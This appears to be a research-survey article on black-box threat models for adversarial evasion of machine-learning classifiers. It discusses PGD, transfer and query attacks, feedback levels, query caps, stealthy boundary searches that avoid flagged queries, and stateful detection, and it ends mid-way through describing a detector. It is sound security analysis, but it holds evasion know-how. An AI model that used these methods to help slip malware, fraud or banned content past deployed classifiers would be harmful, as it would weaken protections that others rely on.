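# Black-box threat models for machine learning APIs and for private models in biometrics, medicine and malware detection

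## Classifiers, APIs and the parts of a threat model

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a program file, to one of a fixed set of classes. Organisations use classifiers to recognise faces, read medical scans and flag malicious software. Some also sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive an answer. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The attack is "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside the model.

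Published black-box attacks differ widely in how much the attacker may know. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) described an attacker who can send altered inputs to a classifier but cannot see its outputs, does not have its training data and does not know its full list of classes. They called this situation realistic for biometric recognition, medicine and malware detection. Whether they are right depends first on what a classifier returns and who receives it.

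### What a classifier computes and what an API returns

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. A higher logit means a stronger prediction for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. A classifier with four classes might produce the following numbers for a photograph of a cat.

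| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 69.6% |
| lynx | 2 | 7.39 | 25.6% |
| fox | 0 | 1.00 | 3.5% |
| dog | −1 | 0.37 | 1.3% |

Because of the division, every probability depends on the class list, the set of labels the classifier can output. If the same classifier had no lynx class, its other three logits would give cat 93.6%, fox 4.7% and dog 1.7%. An outsider who sees only "cat, 69.6%" can work out that other classes share the remaining 30.4%, but not which classes or how many.

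The operator of the API decides how much of the table a caller gets. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and distinguished three levels of feedback. An API may return only the most probable label, here "cat". It may return scores for the k most probable classes, which for k = 2 are cat and lynx. Or it may return a score for every class, in which case a single labelled answer also reveals the class list. A face recognition service may return even less, only "match" or "no match".

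### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could alter a neural network's prediction, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the natural input x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

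The common measure of distance for images is the maximum norm, which is the largest change made to any single pixel. The constraint ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel of 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. This limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label. Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type "highly limited". They point out that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, provided the altered program still does its damage and escapes the detector.

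An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In the example above, an untargeted attacker only has to push the cat logit below one of the others, and the lynx logit is close. An attacker who wants "dog" has to raise the lowest-ranked class to the top, and must also know that the classifier has a class for dogs, which is a serious requirement for anyone who has not seen the class list. Richards and colleagues studied untargeted attacks.

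*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the helpful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by about 1.05, which would lift lynx past cat even though no pixel has changed by more than one per cent of its range.

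Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a way to find such changes in a real network, whose scores are not simple weighted sums. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used starts from a random point within the budget and tries to raise the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It is 0.36 while the cat stands at 69.6%, and would be 2.30 if the cat fell to 10%. PGD repeats three steps:

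1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this tells the attacker whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget: reset any pixel that has strayed further than ε to the nearest permitted value.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. With a step size of α = 0.03 and a maximum change of ε = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps increasing moves to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59, then stops at 0.60. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the desired class.

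Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of full size ε, the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated PGD runs from random starting points ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

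### Goal, capabilities and knowledge

The first step of PGD requires the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A caller who receives only the label "cat" from an API cannot perform that step. Any claim about a classifier's vulnerability therefore needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In an evasion attack, the goal is either any wrong label or a specific one chosen by the attacker. Capabilities include altering inputs, usually within a limit. Knowledge covers the parameters, the architecture (the number, type and size of the network's layers), the training data and the class list.

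*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also criticizes research for often treating an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. This scheme cannot describe an attacker who has guessed half of the class list or has some of the training images.

The names for levels of access also vary in meaning between papers. For Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters completely, while a black-box attacker does not know the model but may have various degrees of access to its answers or training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in a separate survey, *SoK*, call an attack white-box if the attacker has even some information about the model or its original training data. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts "gray-box"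 between white-box and black-box, and adds "no-box" beyond black-box for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access.

A defender who relies on attackers' ignorance takes a risk, even if most attackers today lack the training data and the class list. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. A training set hardly meets the first condition, since a hospital cannot replace leaked patient records the way it would replace a leaked password.

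### Query attacks, transfer attacks and why transfer works

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters of the model under attack, called the target model, has two main ways to attack it. One is a query attack, in which the attacker refines an input step by step using the target's outputs. If the API returns scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker usually starts with an image that already gets the desired wrong label and makes it more like the original while keeping that label.

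A transfer attack can work without answers from the target. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, runs PGD on it with full access, and sends the resulting adversarial example to the target, hoping it fools that model too. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which a surrogate supplies the starting point for a query attack or the target's answers are used to improve the surrogate. Both hybrids need the target's answers, so an attacker who receives none can use only a pure transfer attack.

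Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. These examples fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half in 26.2% of cases, but fooled a network of identical design trained on the other half in only 5.9%, against an ordinary error rate of about 2%. Larger perturbations raised the figures to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors in fewer than 3% of cases. Transfer therefore did not require shared training images, but it was much less frequent without them.

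Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost like weighted sums and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one network also fools others. As evidence, they reported that a deep network and a simple linear one gave the same wrong label for 84.6% of the adversarial examples that fooled both. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are unusually non-linear along these directions, and presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation.

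Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation based on the data instead. Datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes and are meaningless to people. If two models learn the same brittle patterns, one perturbation can mislead both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that these patterns are of little use under other training methods, such as contrastive learning, and look more like shortcuts specific to one method.

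More recent work does not settle why adversarial examples transfer, but it shows that transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. In small controlled experiments, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that transfer rates fell from 98% to 33% to 5% as the models' internal arrangements of features became less alike. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer strongly to shared pretraining, the general training a model receives before training for a specific task. It also warns that a low success rate may reflect a poorly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

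Advice on choosing a surrogate also conflicts. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) recommends surrogates hardened by training on adversarial examples (adversarial training), because perturbations crafted on them mislead many kinds of target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer among hardened models but weak transfer outside that group. An attacker who receives answers from the target can try several surrogates and keep the best, but one who doesn't has to guess which result applies.

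### From the attack of 2016 to the claim of 2021

The best-known early attack on remote services relied on the labels they returned. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that they had trained through the API of MetaMind, a company that hosted such models and returned only labels. They sent a small set of images, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, created new images by shifting the old ones in the directions to which the surrogate was most sensitive, and queried the classifier again. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, six rounds produced 6,400 training inputs. The surrogate was only 67.00% accurate, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it with ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead raised this to 84.24%, and similar attacks on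 models hosted by Amazon and Google reached 96.19% and 88.94%. The attacker did not use the model's parameters or original training set, but did receive a label for every query and knew from the start that there were ten classes, one for each digit.

Richards and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees neither the target's answers nor its list of classes. The attacker's one advantage is a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, which they justified by arguing that companies often discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. They objected that earlier transfer studies without queries had mostly given the surrogate the target's own training data and classes.

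The claim that these threat models are realistic rests on four premises, which can hold or fail separately. Clarifai, which sells image recognition through an API, is the example given of undisclosed classes. Its customers may not know every class, but they do receive answers.

1. **The attacker sees no outputs.** Altered inputs reach the classifier, but the attacker observes no response, direct or indirect.
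2. **The owner holds the training data tightly.** Privacy or competitive advantage keeps the data in-house, and the attacker has to build a separate collection.
3. **The attacker does not know the class list.** The general purpose of the system is easy to guess, but the exact labels differ from one operator to the next.
4. **The owner keeps the model private.** Outsiders cannot obtain its parameters and may be unable to query it at all.

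## What it means to send inputs without seeing outputs

The first of the four premises, that the attacker sees no outputs, rules out every query attack. Whether the premise holds in practice depends on what counts as an output.

### The threat model of 2021

Richards and colleagues set the following conditions:

- The attacker can send altered inputs to the target, but cannot observe a direct or indirect response. Someone in this position is a no-feedback attacker.
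- The attacker does not know the target's training data, and trains the surrogate on an independently built collection.
- The attacker does not know the target's classes. They can guess that their own classes overlap with the target's, but not by how much.
- The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε.
- The surrogate has exactly the same architecture as the target.
- The attack is only worthwhile if at least p% of the altered inputs succeed, and the attacker has one chance to launch it.

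One example is a hospital that uses a model to estimate pain from facial expressions. A patient who wants drugs has a reason to mislead the model. Outsiders cannot query it, and medicine has so many definitions of pain that the patient is unlikely to know the model's exact labels.

The condition on architecture favors the attacker. Richards and colleagues called it pessimistic (for the defender) but thought it reasonable because many operators build on the same published networks, such as ResNet. An attacker who also had to guess the architecture would probably do worse.

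The attacker has one chance for a whole campaign, which may contain many inputs. This restriction is based on the assumption that a failed attack alerts the defender, who then changes the system or otherwise responds in a way that harms the attacker. It is separate from the lack of feedback. For example, a spammer who sends messages every day and never learns which ones arrive has many chances but no feedback, while an intruder at a door with face recognition gets feedback but may have only one chance.

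Together, the two restrictions force the attacker to judge in advance whether the campaign will reach p%, with only the surrogate to test it on. Success against the surrogate is a poor guide to success against the target. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, success against the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success against the target was still low. With one method, running the attack longer raised success against the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against a target hardened by adversarial training, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogate kept rising. The researchers could see these turning points because they had the target's outputs, but an attacker without those outputs doesn't know when to stop.

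### From all scores to no answer

The amount of feedback an attacker gets from a model can vary. The classifier in the previous section gave the photograph of a cat a probability of 69.6% for "cat". Suppose a small change to the photograph lowers the cat logit from 3 to 2.8 and raises the lynx logit from 2 to 2.2. Five attackers with different feedback would see the following.

| Feedback | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
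|---|---|---|
| All scores | cat 69.6%, lynx 25.6%, fox 3.5%, dog 1.3% | cat 61.3%, lynx 33.6%, fox 3.7%, dog 1.4% |
| Top two scores | cat 69.6%, lynx 25.6% | cat 61.3%, lynx 33.6% |
| Top score | cat 69.6% | cat 61.3% |
| Label only | cat | cat |
| Nothing | no answer | no answer |

An attacker trying to change a classifier's label for a photograph from "cat" to "lynx" might make a small alteration that raises the lynx score but leaves the label unchanged. If the attacker sees at least one of the two scores, they know that the alteration helped and can continue in the same direction. If they see only the label, they get the same answer for both versions of the photograph and notice progress only when the lynx score exceeds the cat score. An attacker who sees no output can't tell when the label changes.

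*ZOO* ("zeroth order optimization"; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use a model's scores to attack it without a surrogate. The attacker queries the model twice, once with one pixel value of the image x raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h. If f is a quantity calculated from the scores and v is a unit change in that pixel value, the slope is approximately (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore updated only a few values at a time, starting with the important ones. The same calculation usually fails if the model returns only labels, because both queries return the same label, such as "cat", and the difference is zero.

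An attacker can always ignore extra feedback, so any attack that works with labels also works with scores, but not the reverse. Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack succeeded in 20% of cases within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all scores succeeded almost every time. Researchers have not yet made good use of the extra information when the attacker sees only some of the scores. When Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack to work with only the top score, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label.

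### The four dimensions of Suya and colleagues

Feedback is only one of the ways in which black-box attackers differ. Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks in their survey, all on image classifiers, along four dimensions:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial example.
- Feedback: whether the target returns the label, the top k scores or all scores.
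- Data quality: whether the attacker's data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's data.
- Data quantity: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Feedback matters only for attackers with query access, so the scheme has four columns for access and six rows for data.

| Data overlap | Enough data? | No queries | Label only | Top k scores | All scores |
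|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | studied | studied | studied | studied |
| None | Yes | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial | No | studied | empty | empty | studied |
| Partial | Yes | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete | No | studied | studied | empty | studied |
| Complete | Yes | studied | studied | empty | studied |

Twelve of the 24 cells are empty, and eight of those describe an attacker with plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since attackers can collect many roughly similar images from the internet but are unlikely to obtain data from the same source as a private training set. Someone attacking an unknown medical classifier, for instance, could start from ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The column for top-k scores is also nearly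 empty, with one attack designed for it, although the survey calls these scores the most likely feedback from a commercial API.

Suya and colleagues' survey defines overlap by comparing the distributions from which each side draws its inputs and labels, whereas Richards and colleagues count the training examples and classes that two models share. Two halves of the MNIST digits have no image in common, so their data overlap is 0% by the count of shared examples. The survey would class them as complete overlap because both come from the same distribution.

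The 2021 threat model's place in this table is debatable. On a plain reading of the definitions, it belongs in the cell for partial overlap, enough data and no queries, which the survey marks as empty. The attacker of Richards and colleagues collects data and trains the surrogate on it, and in their experiments this dataset was as large as the target's. Suya and colleagues list the threat model in the rows for insufficient data because they treat attacks that start from a trained surrogate as having no data of their own.

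Unlike the 2021 threat model, the scheme has no dimension for the target's architecture or the number of attempts the attacker gets, and it treats an unknown class list as one aspect of data quality. An attacker who makes no queries may also still get feedback. For example, a malware author may be unable to test a program against the victim's detector, but will learn that it worked if it gets through and contacts them. This would still count as an attack without queries under the survey's scheme, because the feedback came after the final input.

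### Blind, NoBox and no-box attackers

Several other research groups have described attackers who cannot query the target. Their names for this attacker sound interchangeable, but the groups allow the attacker very different amounts of data.

Chen and colleagues used the term "no-box" in 2017 for the hardest black-box case, in which the attacker has harmless images and their labels but knows nothing about the target and may not query it. They did not say how many images the attacker has, and later authors made different assumptions about the number.

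*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blind model" in which the attacker has no access to the classifier but holds a small labelled set from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. For MNIST, the attacker had 100 digits for training and 50 for validation. Targeted attacks with a perturbation of 10% of the possible maximum still transferred in 66% of cases. The attacker never sees the classifier's outputs but does know its classes, because Hosseini and colleagues chose samples that covered every class.

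Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, wrote "NoBox" as an abbreviation of "non-interactive blackbox". Their attacker has three resources:

1. A family of classifiers that includes the target. It can be as narrow as the target itself or as broad as every network of a certain design.
2. A reference dataset similar to the target's training data, for instance from the same distribution.
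3. A representative classifier from the family, which the attacker can train.

The attack is a game between two networks. A generator g alters each example x within the budget, using random noise z, and a classifier f is trained to assign the altered example its correct label y. The game's objective is max over g, min over f, of the average loss L(f(g(x, y, z)), y). The generator therefore trains against the classifier in the family that is hardest to fool, because alterations that fool it should also fool the others. Bose and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium if the family is convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member) and the generator can represent any permitted alteration. Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not meet these conditions, so the proof does not directly apply to them. All classifiers in the family use the same set of labels, so the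 attacker again knows the class list.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) took the term "no-box" from the 2017 paper but allowed the attacker much less data. The attacker has no large dataset and no model trained on one, only at most about 20 images from the same problem domain, usually from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images overfits and makes a poor surrogate. Li and colleagues instead trained auto-encoders, networks that output an image, to turn every picture of a class into one fixed example of that class. With ten face images for each attack, they reduced the accuracy of a celebrity recognition service run by Clarifai from 100% to 15.40%. They needed the service's answers to calculate this figure, but not to make the adversarial examples.

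*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a no-box attacker as one who cannot access the target's training data or outputs and has only some samples that the target probably classifies correctly. The attacker has to presume that the classifications are correct because they cannot see them. Sun and colleagues add that the samples should be few, because an attacker with as many samples as the target's owner could build a similar model, and keeping the training data secret would then be pointless.

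They also disputed the finding that ordinary classifiers make useless surrogates when data is scarce. The early layers of a network, which pick out simple visual features, are much the same whether the network learns from a few images or from millions. An attack on the output of such a surrogate cut the average accuracy of seven targets from 67% to 41%, while the same attack on its early layers cut it to 26%.

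| Attacker | Data | Class list | Target's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, 2017 | Small labelled set from the target's distribution | Known through the labels | Not specified |
| NoBox, 2020 | Reference set similar to the training data | Known | Known to belong to a family |
| No-box, 2020 | About 20 images or fewer from the same domain | Not needed | Unknown |
| No-box, 2022 | A few samples that the target probably gets right | Only the samples' labels | Unknown |
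| Threat model of 2021 | Independent collection with unknown overlap | Unknown | Known |

Richards and colleagues' attacker knows less about the classes than the blind or NoBox attacker, but knows the architecture and has far more data than either no-box definition allows, so it is not simply a stricter version of the no-box attacker. A claim that a classifier withstands "no-box attacks" means little unless it states how many images the attacker had and where they came from.

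### NIST's terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The current edition separates what an attacker can do from what they know (NIST, 2025). One capability is "testing data control", which means that the attacker can alter the inputs a deployed model receives. Another is "query access", which NIST's online glossary (*query access*) defines as the ability to issue queries and obtain predictions. A no-feedback attacker has testing data control but not query access, because they can send inputs but cannot obtain predictions.

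NIST has no glossary entry for "no-box". Its general definition of a black-box attack covers attackers with minimal knowledge or none, who "might have query access". Its passage on black-box evasion assumes query access and divides the attacks into "score-based", where the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and "decision-based", where the attacker receives only the final label. Transfer attacks are under a separate heading, which includes work done without querying the target.

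In this vocabulary, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters is "gray-box". That describes the attacker in the 2021 paper by Richards and colleagues, who also use "gray-box" for transfer attacks with imperfect knowledge. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. This argument supports the claim that query attacks are realistic, but not the claim that attackers often see no outputs.

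### When feedback exists

A no-feedback attacker must not receive even an indirect response from the classifier. Indirect feedback can be hard to identify, but a workable test is whether anything the attacker can observe would tend to be different if the classifier had given a different answer. If so, the attacker has feedback, even if it is slow or unreliable and even if they never look at it.

A system's response time can also count as output. NIST defines a side channel as a way to infer a secret from features such as running time, memory use or power consumption. If a service sends every user the same receipt but takes longer to send it for files it flags as suspicious, users can get feedback by timing the response.

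A gate that opens only for faces it recognises gives feedback, because the person in front of it sees the result at once. Suya and colleagues count "match" or "mismatch" as label-only feedback. Someone who can return every morning with a different disguise could run a slow query attack. If guards detain anyone the gate rejects, the answer comes too late to be of use, but this limits the number of attempts and does not hide the result. If the gate opens for everyone while a camera compares faces with a watchlist, and a match only alerts a guard out of sight, the attacker learns nothing until the guard acts.

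An insurer may use a classifier to look for fraud and pay claims a month after they are filed. A fraudster still gets feedback, because the classifier's output affects whether the money arrives, but that feedback is slow and noisy. NIST notes that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At one claim a month, 1,000 queries would take more than 83 years. A gang could file many claims at once, but it could not use the result of one claim to improve another in the same batch.

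Staff decisions make a payment a noisy sign of the classifier's output. Suppose the insurer pays 90% of the claims that the classifier passes and 20% of those that it flags. A payment then multiplies the odds that the classifier passed the claim by 4.5, but does not prove that it did. The same difficulty arises in the hospital example of Richards and colleagues, where the patient cannot query the pain model but does find out whether the doctor prescribes the drug. If the model influences the doctor, the patient gets indirect information about its output, and the example does not fully meet the paper's own condition.

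Some platforms could hide a post from other users while still showing it to its author, so an attacker couldn't tell from their own screen whether the post was hidden. They could check from a second account, which would in effect give them a label for every attempt. Without a second account, the number of replies still gives a rough indication, although a post may also go unanswered because nobody found it interesting. The attacker gets no feedback only if they can see neither whether the post is visible to others nor how others react to it.

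An attacker who has a copy of the model on their own computer gets more feedback than any of the others. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The attacker cannot read the parameters but can query the model without limit, and may receive all its scores. The attacker is also no longer limited to a single attempt, because failures need not alert the defender unless the product reports them to its maker. If the installed copy differs from the version the victim runs, it is only a surrogate for the target, but a much closer one than a model trained on guessed classes. If the parameters are not encrypted, the attacker can compute gradients directly, and the attack on the copy is white-box.

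## Why an attacker may get no usable answer

An attacker may get no feedback, or feedback that is too slow or expensive to use, for five reasons. The model may serve only the operator's own staff. The attacker's input may reach the model through someone else. The result may come late and mixed with human decisions. Queries may cost money or be limited. A failed attempt may alert the defender. The first two can hide the answer altogether, while the other three usually leave some feedback but limit how much the attacker can use.

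### Models that outsiders cannot query

Companies use some models only internally, as Richards and colleagues pointed out. A network intrusion detector, for example, scans an organisation's traffic and sends its alerts to the security staff, not to whoever sent the traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that these systems are not designed for outsiders to query.

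Keeping a model's answers internal denies an attacker feedback only if the attacker can't see how the organization responds to them and no employee helps the attacker. If an intrusion detector automatically blocks a suspicious connection, the intruder sees the connection fail. An employee with access to the model could also test inputs for an outsider.

An input can also reach the model through a third party. Suya and colleagues describe this as one-way communication through an indirect victim. Their example is an attacker whose malware has to get past the victim's classifier, which the attacker cannot query first. A spammer who writes to strangers is in a similar position.

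But an attacker may be able to become a customer of the same service. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) mentions that users of an email provider can't access its spam classifier but can see how it classifies each message. A spammer could open an account with the recipient's provider, send drafts to it and see whether they land in the inbox or the spam folder. Similarly, a malware author may be able to buy the victim's antivirus product. This doesn't work if the recipient has trained their own filter and nobody else can subscribe to it.

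### Late answers and human decisions

In some systems, the answer depends on much more than one model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including query attacks. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result combines several layers and is not immediate. If a post disappears a day later, the spammer can't tell which layer rejected it or whether a neural network was involved.

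The spammer may not need to know which layer blocked a post. They want the post to survive every layer, so they can treat the whole system, including any human reviewers, as one black box that returns one label. The attack then depends on how long each label takes and whether the spammer can continue without it.

At one answer every 30 days, a fraudster who needed 1,000 answers in sequence from the insurer in the previous section would wait about 82 years. Real query attacks are not entirely sequential, however. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, divide the work of label-only attacks into two operations:

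- **Direction tests** check whether a change in a certain direction produces the wrong label. Many attacks test a whole set of random directions before they choose the next step. These tests do not depend on each other, so the attacker can send them all at once.
- **Boundary searches** look for the point between two images at which the label changes. Most attacks use binary search, which tests the midpoint, discards one half and repeats. Each query depends on the previous answer.

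Suppose the 1,000 queries consist of 20 iterations, each with 40 direction tests and a ten-step binary search that narrows the boundary's location to one of 1,024 intervals. An attacker with several accounts can send one query from each every 30 days, and so can run direction tests in parallel and test several points of a boundary search in the same round.

| Accounts | Rounds per iteration | Total queries | Duration |
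|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 82 years |
| 10 | 7 | 1,400 | 11.5 years |
| 40 | 3 | 2,400 | 4.9 years |
| 1,023 | 2 | 21,260 | 3.3 years |

The first 40 accounts shorten the attack by about 77 years, while the next 983 shorten it by less than two more and the attack then needs almost nine times as many queries. Adding more accounts would not make this attack faster, because each search has to wait for the direction tests and each iteration for the previous one. If the operator retrains the model during the attack, the earlier answers may be out of date.

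Human decisions make the answers less reliable, but repetition can reduce the errors. In the insurance example, the insurer pays 90% of the passed claims and 20% of the flagged ones, so a fraudster who relies on the outcome of one claim misreads 10% of the passed claims and 20% of the flagged ones. If they file three equivalent claims and go by the majority, these figures fall to 2.8% and 10.4%, provided that staff decide each claim independently. This takes three times as many accounts but no extra time, and the insurer's staff may become suspicious if they see several very similar claims.

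### Prices and limits on queries

Per-query fees do little to stop an attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner reported that in 2019 Google's image recognition API cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed 1,800 queries per minute. One of the attacks they tested needed 14,720 queries on average, which would have cost about $20 and taken just over eight minutes.

A cap on the number of queries is more of an obstacle. With a limit of 100 queries per account, the same attack would need 148 accounts. But newer attacks need fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the first label-only attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and that later work reduced this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their own tests on ImageNet photographs, an untargeted attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries, which would require four accounts. A cap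 is therefore more effective when opening another account requires a verified identity or a hospital appointment than when it requires only an email address.

### Why flagged queries cost more than others

Richards and colleagues assumed that a failed attack alerts the defender and ends the attacker's only chance. Debenedetti and colleagues treat failure as a cost instead. A social media platform simply publishes a harmless photograph, but if its classifier flags an upload as nudity, the platform may restrict or close the account. They express the cost of an attack as

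cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier assigns to a forbidden class, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. If a basic query costs 1 cent and a flagged one costs an extra $10, an attack with 300 queries costs $503 if 50 of them are flagged and $2,003 if 200 are.

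Published attacks had tried to reduce only the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these attacks against an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. In every attack, at least half of the queries were flagged.

| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
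| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

The figures are medians. The totals for RayS are not directly comparable with those for the other attacks in the table, because RayS had to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, while the others had to reach a certain overall distance from the original image.

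An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by changing how they search for the classifier's boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between an image that the classifier accepts and one that it flags. Binary search finds it in about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. If the attacker starts at the accepted image and moves one position at a time, the search may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move in steps of about 32 positions until a query is flagged, then return to the last accepted position and move one position at a time. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

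With such changes, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. However, the stealthiest versions of attacks that limit the overall distance needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. The modified RayS needed only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of nude images, using 200 pictures and allowing changes of up to 32/255 per pixel. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified version needed more queries, 311, but only 79 were flagged. The detector's API did not penalize flagged queries, so they estimated the consequences from Meta's published rules, which restrict an account for one day after seven violations. An attacker who abandons each account at that point would use 25 accounts with the original attack and 12 with the modified one.

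From these rules and similar ones at Twitter, they made an educated guess that a flagged query is about 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as an unflagged one. This estimate would be much too low for someone who risks arrest at a border gate. It could be too high for a patient attacker, who can wait a day and use the account again, although further violations lead to longer restrictions.

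The single-chance assumption therefore fits some targets much better than others. Someone who can buy a dozen social media accounts has many chances and learns the classifier's label from every rejection. A transfer attack may be the better choice for an attacker who cannot risk even one flagged query, even if the target would answer. Debenedetti and colleagues call transfer attacks perfectly stealthy because they send no test queries to the target, but note their limited success.

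### Defences that look for runs of similar queries

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of the same input, and a defender can look for this pattern. The method of Chen, Carlini and Wagner judges a series of queries, whereas earlier detectors had tried to decide whether a single input was adversarial. It works as follows:

1. The service stores each account's recent queries.
2. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, and gives similar numbers to images that look alike.
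3. For every new query, the service calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service reports an attack and can cancel the account.

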